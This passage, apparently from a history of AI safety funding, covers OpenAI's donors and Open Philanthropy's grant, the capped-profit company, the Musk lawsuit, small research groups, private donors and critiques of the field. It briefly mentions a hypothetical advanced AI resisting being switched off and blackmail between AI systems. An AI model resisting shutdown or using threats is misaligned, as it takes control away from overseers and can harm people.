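| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $11,237,676 | $2,569,398 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $28,668,228 | $7,129,835 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $51,549,009 | $2,172,385 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $3,332,917 | $30,772,197 |
| Total | $130,510,989 | $94,787,830 | |

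OpenAI had received about 13% of the announced sum by the end of 2019. The figure in the spending column falls in 2019 because most of the work moved to a new company that year.

These figures don't identify the donors, but the lawsuit has revealed some of them. According to the trial report *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), Musk conceded that he had mentioned the billion but testified that he gave $38 million, saying he had lost faith in the mission. OpenAI puts his contribution at less than $45 million and other donors' at more than $90 million, which fits the returns well. Musk's lower figure may exclude non-cash gifts. He gave the $38 million through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, so a list of direct donors might not have included him.

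Open Philanthropy's $30 million and Musk's $38 million make up about half of the total. Most of the other amounts are not public. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced new donors, including Tallinn; Jed McCaleb, who had given MIRI its largest gift of 2013; and Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve. It also said Hoffman was greatly increasing his contribution. Another trial report, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, also lists Amazon's cloud business and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, as major donors.

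Musk stopped his payments during an argument about who would control OpenAI, and Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Altman testified that this left the organisation "on a shoestring". In 2018 OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million but got just under half. Its net assets at the end of that year would have covered about two weeks of spending.

### Open Philanthropy's grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead, and in March 2017 it recommended $30 million in general support over three years. Open Philanthropy got no shares because the money was a grant, but Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality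 basic research.

Open Philanthropy openly sought influence through its grant to OpenAI. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably be useful on its own, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It also hoped that a safety programme at a leading laboratory would make the subject more respectable and give researchers better jobs. It knew of only two laboratories that clearly met its criteria, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Google already funded DeepMind.

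OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had disagreed about openness. Open Philanthropy thought that distributing AI widely might reduce the risks, but that keeping some breakthroughs secret might also be important. By 2017 OpenAI had said it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

If Open Philanthropy paid a third of the grant each year, it supplied about 30% of OpenAI's contributions in 2017 and 2019 and 20% in 2018, well under its usual limit of half. The personal ties Open Philanthropy disclosed between Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano are more troubling than those behind most of its grants, because it was mainly paying for Karnofsky's influence as a director. The ties could make him better informed about the laboratory, but also less willing to oppose it.

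### The capped-profit company

In early 2017 OpenAI's founders calculated how much computing power they might need to build artificial general intelligence and concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes a court filing by Musk's side, which also describes the founders' concern that donations could not cover this cost. They discussed setting up a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded most of the shares, full control and the job of chief executive, and the others refused. He then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. After leaving the board, he told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

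In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, so the cap would only matter if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. In that case, the nonprofit would receive profits that an ordinary company would have paid to its shareholders.

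Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times what the nonprofit had received in four years of donations, and by 2023 its investments totalled $13 billion. Donations soon became a very small part of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists only $2.7 million in contributions. It also lists GPT-3, a language model OpenAI built through the company, among its research achievements.

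Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose and profiting from it. He said he had given his money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts came without conditions and that he had supported a for-profit arm himself. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, including a claim against Microsoft for helping OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk announced an appeal the next day, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

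The jury never considered whether Musk's gifts carried conditions or whether the founders had broken them. OpenAI had changed its structure again in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with 26% of a new for-profit company and Microsoft with 27%.

### Whether safety money sped up AI

Some effective altruists think the OpenAI grant was one of the worst that Open Philanthropy made. Most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was on making AI more capable, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged, and the grant was for general support, so it helped pay for that work. The grant also helped a second well-funded laboratory compete with DeepMind, and a race between developers could leave less time for safety. Open Philanthropy's approval may have encouraged people worried about AI to work at OpenAI, where they could end up helping to build the technology that worried them.

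Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant probably helped keep OpenAI going, or at least growing, until it could attract investors. The grant was arguably too small to matter over the whole period, since it was less than a quarter of 1% of what Microsoft later invested and Google was already spending heavily on AI. That argument is weaker for 2017 and 2018, when Musk had stopped giving and OpenAI was short of cash. Even then, Hoffman stepped in, so other donors might have replaced Open Philanthropy too.

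Karnofsky defends the grant by saying that it gave Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He was a director from 2017 until 2021, including when OpenAI created the capped-profit company, but it is hard to find a public decision that he clearly changed. He may still have had influence, since much of what a director does is private. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. By then, even a majority of the board could not enforce its decision to dismiss the chief executive. A single seat probably gave more influence in 2017, when OpenAI was still small and depended on donors.

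Safety research may also have sped up AI. Companies used the method behind the simulated backflip to train language models to follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract huge numbers of customers and a great deal of investment. Christiano has argued that researchers needed a basic method like this before they could tackle harder alignment problems, and that it sped up progress only modestly. He is probably right that somebody else would soon have developed something similar, because any company selling a language model wants it to do what customers ask. But for the same reason, companies would probably have paid for this research anyway, which makes it a less obvious use of charitable money.

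### Counting the safety work

OpenAI's total budget is a poor guide to its spending on safety. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5 each. It assumes that each researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads. At that rate, OpenAI's safety work would have cost $150,000 to $450,000 a year, or 1% to 4% of what it spent in 2016.

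For all three companies together, the same assumptions give a yearly cost of $1.2 million to $2.1 million. Actual spending in 2016 was lower, since most of DeepMind's safety staff arrived near the end of the year. The numbers are rough because they come partly from conversations with researchers and partly from hearsay about hiring. They also leave out people who worked for other reasons on related problems, such as checking that software behaves as intended.

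The assumed cost may also be too low for OpenAI. Olah, who had moved there from Google, received about $420,000 in 2019 from the nonprofit and related organisations, excluding overheads. Competition for AI researchers had pushed up pay throughout the laboratory. In 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, earned $1.9 million, more than MIRI's total spending that year.

High pay at companies makes the field's growth, measured by spending, look faster than it was. AI Impacts notes that several important researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute. If a researcher had been living on a small grant, moving to OpenAI could raise the estimated cost of their work about tenfold without adding anyone to the field. That is an extreme case, since MIRI spent about $250,000 per researcher in 2016. The researcher might also achieve more at a company, with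 better equipment and colleagues who build the systems being studied.

Job titles also aren't enough to identify safety researchers. Amodei joined OpenAI to work on safety, but its 2018 tax return lists him as research director, with a salary of $384,167. He co-authored the paper on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it worried about misuse. His salary could reasonably be counted as spending on safety, on ordinary AI research, or partly on each.

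## Small groups and the private donors behind them

OpenAI paid Olah about $420,000 in 2019. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what might follow, spent $316,398 in total that year, more than three times its 2018 spending.

### AI Impacts

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, then a part-time researcher at MIRI, started AI Impacts in 2014. It was little more than a website. In January 2015, MIRI announced that a donor had paid to improve it. In May of that year, Grace (2015) asked readers for money, arguing that better forecasts were a neglected part of preparing for AI and that cheap projects could improve them.

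By July 2015, Grace had two grants for AI Impacts. FHI gave $8,700 for work until September, and the Future of Life Institute's competition provided $49,310 for the following year. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace 2015), the money would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and running the website.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023) describes the two main projects. One compared the brain with supercomputers to help predict when hardware could do what a brain does, given the right software. AI Impacts measured both in "traversed edges per second", which is how quickly a computer can follow the connections in a large network. This is probably a fairer comparison than counting calculations, since neurons spend much of their time passing signals to each other. In December 2017 Grace estimated a 30% chance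 that brain-level hardware was already available for the cost of a human worker, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer.

The other project was about whether AI might improve in a sudden jump, which would give people less warning. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had disagreed about this in 2012. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in other technologies, and its examples included rockets and the height of the Burj Khalifa. These examples show that jumps happen, but estimating how often also requires a count of technologies that improved smoothly, which AI Impacts had not yet published in 2018. That year Grace examined 11 arguments for expecting a jump in AI and found them generally unconvincing.

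Some of the early work cost little because others had already gathered the data. In spring 2015 AI Impacts was going through old AI predictions that MIRI had collected. It also found a significant error in published research that had concluded that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts. An AI Impacts article estimated that all the world's computers could run only a fairly small number of digital copies of human brains. The group's best-known work was a 2017 survey of AI researchers.

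This was a lot for one or two part-time people, but they were slow to publish formally, and few outsiders noticed the early articles. More money did not quickly produce more results either. Grace said that most of the work from 2019, the group's most expensive year so far, was still unpublished.

Open Philanthropy began supporting AI Impacts in December 2016 with $32,000, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts*. It renewed its support in 2018 with $100,000 over two years, paid through MIRI. Open Philanthropy's four grants come to $190,010, but AI Impacts spent about $466,000 between 2017 and 2019, so most of its money must have come from elsewhere. Adam Gleave gave some of it after winning the 2017 donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where to give it. The pooled sum makes careful research worthwhile for the winner, and the other donors don't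 need to do any. *AI Impacts*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022, two and a half times as much as from Open Philanthropy.

### Three other small groups

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. AI was only one of its subjects. The institute spent about $775,000 from 2015 to 2019, less than half of what MIRI spent in 2015 alone. Its spending fell from about $170,000 in 2016 to $117,000 in 2017, when grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended. In December 2018 Gordon Irlam, a private donor, gave it $250,000, more than it had spent that year.

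In 2017 Baum published a survey that tried to cover every project in the world aiming to build artificial general intelligence, including what each was doing about safety. The survey was ambitious for such a small institute, though it did little to separate serious contenders like DeepMind from much weaker projects. After Irlam's gift the institute took on a second full-time employee, but it published less in 2019 than before. It attributed this partly to timing and partly to a decision to put quality first.

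The Foundational Research Institute, founded in 2013, studied how to prevent futures with enormous amounts of suffering, including ones that AI might cause. Its parent charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, funded it and did not let donors earmark gifts for it. The foundation spent $836,622 in 2018 and $1,125,000 in 2019, and by then it did little besides fund the institute.

In 2018, Tobias Baumann set out one of the institute's ideas, a way to reduce the harm from blackmail between powerful AI systems. A blackmailer might threaten to harm whatever an AI values most, such as people. Baumann suggested giving the AI an extra, pointless goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a certain size. If threatening to make the sphere is easier, a blackmailer will choose that threat, and carrying it out will hurt nobody. The AI might still give in, so the extra goal makes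 blackmail less harmful but not necessarily less successful.

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought in San Francisco in 2018. It spent $500,000 that year and $1 million the next, and Open Philanthropy was among its funders. Ought was testing Christiano's idea that people could supervise an AI on tasks too hard to check directly if they broke each task into pieces they could check. It built a web application in which people split a question into simpler questions that others could answer separately.

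Producing answers this way turned out to need an extremely large number of pieces. In 2019 Ought moved to the easier problem of judging existing answers, and tried using GPT-2 in place of some of the people. A disappointing result like this is still worth funding, because if the idea doesn't work, it is much better to find out before anyone relies on it to control a powerful AI.

The Median Group, founded in 2018, spent almost no money in its first two years but published models of when advanced AI might arrive. Its members in effect donated their time to the research.

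### Jaan Tallinn

*Timeline of AI safety* names Tallinn and Thiel as the key funders of the field up to 2012. Thiel seems to have stopped giving, but Tallinn went on to give far more. His early gifts, to the Singularity Institute, MIRI, CSER and the Puerto Rico conference, were modest. In December 2017 he gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative about $5 million, fifty times what he had given MIRI four years earlier.

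Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher who took leave in 2017, founded and led the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It provided staff for university groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and helped Jaan Tallinn decide where to donate. Between December 2018 and November 2019, it made $1,615,933 in grants, including $600,000 to MIRI.

In mid-2019 the initiative handed this grant-making to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with about $2 million of Tallinn's money. The change was limited because the initiative's board members also advised the fund. However, the fund adopted a new procedure for combining the views of many evaluators, so that no single adviser decided where the money went.

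Its first round gave $880,000 to six organisations:

| Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | $280,000 |
| LessWrong | $260,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $130,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $110,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $60,000 |
| CSER | $40,000 |

Almost three-quarters of the money went to 80,000 Hours, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which mainly help people find a career, discuss ideas or think more clearly. These groups may well have brought researchers into the field, but a strict count of spending on AI safety research would exclude most of this money. Nearly a fifth went to CSER and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. The second round had 28 recipients, and its largest grant, $300,000, went to a longevity research institute.

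Tallinn's giving, much of it for AI safety, grew to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021. *Timeline of AI safety* attributes the increase mainly to the price of ether and to a pledge he had made in 2020. Like the cryptocurrency gifts MIRI received in 2017, his giving depended partly on a volatile market.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Donors with much less money than Tallinn could give to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, set it up in 2017. The fund's first manager, Nick Beckstead, also investigated grants for Open Philanthropy. In the first year he made one fairly small grant, related to AI, and left the other 96% of the money unspent. He could already recommend grants from a much larger budget, so he had little reason to use the fund for anything Open Philanthropy would support anyway.

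In posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, Henry Stanley and Evan Gaensbauer criticised the fund's inactivity. The centre responded by changing the management and promising regular grants. In 2019 the fund's four unpaid managers were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Alex Zhu and Matt Wage, who had helped pay for CSER's early work.

The new managers gave much of the money to individuals and small projects. Some grants paid for independent research or events, and others supported people while they learned to do research. Ordinary donors would have had trouble finding these people, and most would not have known how to assess them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists such grants, including $41,337 for Nuño Sempere's independent research on forecasting and $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of AI alignment.

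Grants to individuals are also easy to attack, because they can look like a small community paying its friends. In the second round of 2019, for example, the managers again recommended a grant that forum users had harshly criticised after the first round. The grant was roughly $20,000, about 1.3% of the year's recommendations. Habryka had published long explanations of his reasoning, which gave critics something specific to argue with. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve every grant, rejected this one on its merits.

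The centre also declined to approve a second grant to the Center for Applied Rationality. The managers had recommended $300,000 for it over the year, a fifth of the total, but the fund paid only half. Some donors objected that they did not need a fund to find such a well-known charity. Private donors paid for every grant the centre turned down that year, so its veto protected people who had given to the fund but did not stop the projects.

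### Choosing without a staff

Donors who preferred to choose for themselves had no equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety. From 2016, a donor with a background in finance published a yearly review of the field's research and charities. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* identifies him by his pseudonym, Larks. A year after it appeared, the first edition was tied for the most upvoted post in the history of the Effective Altruism Forum.

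Larks treated the charities roughly as a financial analyst treats companies. He read the papers each had produced that year, judged how useful they were, and compared them with its budget. He gave extra credit for work that nobody else would have done. Since there was no agreed measure of how much a paper reduced the risk, he relied on his own judgement. He mostly ignored conferences and public outreach because he could not tell what they had achieved.

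He also estimated how urgently each charity needed money, by dividing its cash and pledged funding by its planned budget for the next year. At the end of 2019 the figures looked like this:

| | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Cash and pledges | Years covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $6 million | $6.8 million | $9.35 million | 1.4 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2 million | $2.15 million | $4.65 million | 2.2 |
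| Effective Altruism Foundation | $1.125 million | $995,000 | $1.43 million | 1.4 |
| Ought | $1 million | $2.5 million | $1.8 million | 0.7 |
| AI Impacts | $316,398 | $325,000 | $269,590 | 0.8 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $250,000 | $250,000 | $310,000 | 1.2 |

This measure makes charities with ambitious plans look needier. Ought looks like the neediest group in the table because it hoped to spend two and a half times as much as in 2019. At its 2019 rate of spending, its money would have lasted 1.8 years, longer than MIRI's. The measure also works badly for university centres. Oxford, for example, required some groups to have the money for a researcher's whole contract before hiring anyone, so a centre could hold years of funding and still be unable to afford another researcher.

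Larks warned the figures were only suggestive. He admitted he could not follow some of the mathematics, and he thought most papers on strategy added little, a view that counted against groups like AI Impacts. FHI also asked him not to assess it in 2017, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had him remove its entry in 2018. In 2019 he did not evaluate Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund because he had conflicts of interest with both.

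He published his decisions in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers could make up their minds first. In 2016 he favoured MIRI and FHI, with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. He stopped giving to MIRI in 2018 because it had begun keeping most of its research private and he could no longer judge the work. In 2019 he chose the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Ought. He also planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund for the first time. He disagreed with some of its grants, but it could reach small projects that he could not.

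## How much was spent in total, and how few sources it came from

Larks compared charities one at a time. In February 2017 Sebastian Farquhar had tried to add up the whole field, in a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog that AI Impacts also published. He counted the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. His figures, in millions of dollars, end with a forecast for 2017:

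| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | No figure |
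| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Spending grew by 87% in 2015 and doubled in 2016, and Farquhar expected it to grow another 39% in 2017, an average of 73% a year. In 2014, MIRI and FHI did almost all the work. By 2016, Farquhar found, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. Most were presumably university teams with grants from the 2015 competition.

### How Farquhar counted

Farquhar included self-described AI safety projects and projects that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation worked on AI safety only part of the time, he estimated that share from its list of projects. He left out near-term AI policy and researchers who worked on checking, controlling or explaining software for reasons other than AI safety.

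He tried to count money when people did the work, rather than when a funder announced a grant. For the Future of Life Institute's grants, he assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. The delay is reasonable, because money takes months to get through a university, but it greatly affects the growth rates. The institute paid out about $2.6 million in research grants in 2015. Counting those payments in 2015 would raise his total for that year to $5.9 million and probably eliminate most of the doubling in 2016.

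The non-profit figures are the most reliable. The spending reported on MIRI's tax returns accounts for the whole non-profit row in 2014 and 2015. Farquhar apparently counted all of MIRI's spending as technical research, including workshops and administration. His 2017 forecast for non-profits was good, though slightly low, since MIRI alone spent $2.12 million that year.

The company figures are much less reliable because they are based on his rough guesses about how many safety researchers each company had at the end of 2016. Most of DeepMind's had only just arrived by then, so $1.6 million is probably too high for the year.

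### What does not fit

Farquhar's charts show a total of $10.5 million for 2017, $1.4 million more than his table. He explains that the charts include an assumed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, whose plans he did not know. That leaves about $400,000 unexplained. Including the center only in 2017 also exaggerates the growth in spending, because it had already spent $920,000 in 2015, when his table lists nothing for rationality training.

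Farquhar also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table shows growth of 61%. The increase in 2015 was 16%, so he may have been thinking of the wrong year, or he may have revised the table without changing the text.

This matters because he concluded that non-technical work was falling behind. In his table, it fell behind in 2015, when technical spending rose by 147%. In 2016, non-technical work as a whole grew by 104%, slightly faster than technical research. For 2017 he forecast a sixfold increase in outreach, more than a third of that year's expected growth, but he didn't name anyone who would spend the money.

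He also warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when many academic grants would end. The field as a whole avoided it because Open Philanthropy made a large award to FHI and MIRI received cryptocurrency donations. Some professors with small grants may not have avoided it, since the Future of Life Institute's second round was much smaller than its first.

### Extending the count to 2019

No equally detailed count covers 2018 and 2019, but the accounts and grants of the main organisations allow a rough one, again in millions of dollars:

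| | 2018 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, Ought and AI Impacts | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Other academic grants | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| FHI | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Company safety teams | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Total | 11.9 | 18.1 |

The first two rows come from the organisations' own spending figures. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's figure for 2018 is a fifth of its five-year founding grant. The other academic grants are the last part of the 2015 competition money, based on Farquhar's schedule, and Open Philanthropy's awards to doctoral students and in Montreal and Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's awards are spread evenly over their terms.

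The last two rows are the least certain. FHI's 2018 figure is roughly its yearly budget in early 2017. Its 2019 figure is a third of its three-year award and is almost certainly too high, because the award also covered other subjects and FHI left much of it unspent. The company figure repeats Farquhar's forecast for 2017 and is probably too low, given how much OpenAI and DeepMind grew. The table also leaves out some small groups and whatever work the two Cambridge centres did on catastrophic AI risk.

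With these caveats, spending grew by about 31% in 2018 and 52% in 2019, and totaled roughly $51 million from 2014 to 2019. Open Philanthropy alone awarded more than twice that amount for AI between 2015 and 2019. Its yearly awards are also a poor guide to the trend, since they fell by two-thirds in 2018 while spending kept rising.

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives a much higher figure for 2019, $40 million. This is the average of Open Philanthropy's awards over 2017 to 2019, plus a rough guess for other donors. Averaging was sensible because Open Philanthropy often makes grants lasting three years or more. A third of the awards to OpenAI and Georgetown is $28 million, so those two recipients probably account for about 70% of the estimate. Georgetown had five years to spend its money, so a three-year average overstates its likely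 spending in 2019 by about $7 million.

Adding $11 million for Georgetown and $10 million for OpenAI to the table's $18 million gives $39 million, close to the higher figure of $40 million. The match is partly luck, but the two figures differ mainly in whether those grants are counted as AI safety. OpenAI mostly worked on making AI more capable, and Georgetown mostly advised officials on ordinary security questions, so the lower figure is closer to what people deliberately spent to prevent an AI catastrophe.

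Headcounts provide another check on the spending figure. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 430 of the most committed effective altruists worked on AI in 2019, while Larks's review that year covered around 110 published researchers. Spread across 110 researchers, $18.1 million is about $165,000 each, which is plausible once overheads are included. Across 430 people it is only $42,000 each, so many of them must have been students, part-timers or employees of organisations outside the count.

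Funding has since grown greatly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

### Academic work outside the count

In 2020 a doctoral student argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that totals like Farquhar's made AI safety look more neglected than it was. The student estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Some of their research made existing systems safer, and some of that might also help control much more advanced ones. Research on robustness is an example, since a system that breaks when its input is slightly noisy is both less useful and less safe.

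The student multiplied the number of academics by a series of guessed percentages. For example, if there are 90,000 academics, 5% of their work bears on the safety of current systems, and 10% of that safety work also helps with advanced AI, their contribution is equivalent to 450 researchers. The student discounted such work by 80% because its authors weren't aiming at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 90, not far below the 110 in Larks's review. If only 1% of the safety work carries over to advanced AI, the result is nine researchers. The student warned readers not to trust the model's averages and claimed only that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated field's.

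Academics had developed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers goals from behaviour, before Russell applied it to AI risk. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* lists interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool such a network) among the relevant areas that it barely covers.

A commenter, Buck, replied that making advanced AI safe probably requires "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else rarely solve the central problems. He gave the student about a 30% chance of being roughly right. The student had claimed that academia and the dedicated field contributed about equally, but had listed nine academic contributions from two decades and considered two from the dedicated field in a single recent year more significant. Buck found this hard to reconcile with the claim. He guessed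 that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, in which case including academia would raise the total by about 43%. Another commenter pointed out that nobody says animal welfare gets enough attention because so many biologists study animals.

Buck's objection is fairly strong for problems that appear only in very capable systems, such as a machine that resists being switched off. It is weaker for interpretability, where a method can be useful whatever its inventor intended. The student also accepted that AI safety was still highly neglected relative to its importance.

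Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. This would include work on self-driving cars and biased hiring software, and Farquhar's total would be only a small part of it. They argue that this definition conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations talk. Farquhar's narrower boundary is right for measuring how much people spent on trying to prevent a catastrophe, but it is little help in estimating how much useful knowledge they could draw on.

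### A few technology fortunes

Most of the money in Farquhar's narrow field came from very few people. If recipients spent Open Philanthropy's awards at an even rate, those awards paid for at least $9.2 million of the $18.1 million in the 2019 table: $4.1 million at FHI, $2.6 million at MIRI, $1.1 million at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and $1.4 million in other academic grants. That is about half of the total, although Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of any one organisation's budget. Including Georgetown raises its share to about 70%. Nearly all of this money came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune.

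Much of the rest also came from technology, through Thiel, Tallinn and MIRI's cryptocurrency donors, and Google paid for DeepMind's safety team. According to Farquhar, most of the money for academic technical research in 2016 came through the Future of Life Institute, so it was mainly Musk's. The Leverhulme Trust, Templeton World Charity Foundation, the insurer Amlin and the European Research Council were funders from outside technology, but they mostly paid for work only partly about AI.

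Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still the dominant funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it gave $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total for the funders listed, though some of the money appears twice.

Farquhar's method makes funding look more concentrated than a wider definition of the field would. He relied on people in the field to tell him who belonged to it, and many of them knew the same donors. The Future of Life Institute paid for the project behind his estimate. Counting relevant academic work would add money from governments, universities and companies, making the field look less neglected and less dependent on a few donors.

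### Criticism of the donors' influence

Sociological criticism came later, when Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In their example, a student worried about the ethics of AI joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and ends up building language models at a company. The community recruits people through its ideas, and the recruits then produce research and forecasts that develop those ideas.

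Their main example of a funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, existed only in 2022, but earlier grants are good evidence that donors built a community as well as buying research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round went mostly to career advice, a forum and rationality training, and Open Philanthropy paid for both forecasts and doctoral students. These grants aren't evidence that the community was wrong, since every discipline trains students in its own assumptions.

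Having so few funders is more worrying in AI safety than in most fields, because mistakes are corrected so slowly. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that nobody can learn from repeated extinctions, so funders have to judge grants by indirect signs, and their choice of signs depends on what they already believe. Campos and Schiff also think Open Philanthropy's money spread its strategic views. From 2015, influence moved from MIRI, which expected a sudden jump in AI and thought safety extremely difficult, to people such as Karnofsky, Christiano and Amodei, who expected more gradual progress and wanted to work closely with AI companies.

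However, the donors did not all favor the same research. Open Philanthropy's advisers were mostly unconvinced by agent foundations, but MIRI kept growing because cryptocurrency investors liked it. Campos and Schiff quote the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but also describe bitter disagreements within it, including over whether the OpenAI grant did more harm than good. Several rich donors with different tastes probably gave the field more variety than a single donor would have, though they had similar backgrounds.

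In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute, and Émile Torres trace much of the motivation for building human-level AI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes from the eugenics tradition are still widespread in the movement to build human-level AI. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They would rather researchers built systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

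Some of this history is accurate. Bostrom and Sandberg had both been Extropians, the Singularity Institute began by trying to build a superhuman machine, and Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI while it was trying to do the same. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. A machine with the wrong goals could be dangerous even if the first people to say so had objectionable views. The argument also applies better to companies building human-level AI than to everyone who studies its risks, many of whom would like those companies to slow down.

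Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, give a more mixed account, based partly on dozens of interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism. They agree that donors had great influence. Funders backed AI safety largely on intuition about how much good it might do, and trusted self-taught people over established experts. A 2019 survey they cite, covering all of effective altruism and not only AI safety, found that the movement's members were mostly young, white, male and highly educated.

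But the interviewees did not simply adopt the funders' views. Some doubted the numbers behind the case for AI safety, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the leaders' interest in existential risk might seem out of touch to other members. Taillandier and colleagues attribute the movement's turn towards AI to these conflicts, rather than seeing it as a logical consequence of one ideology.

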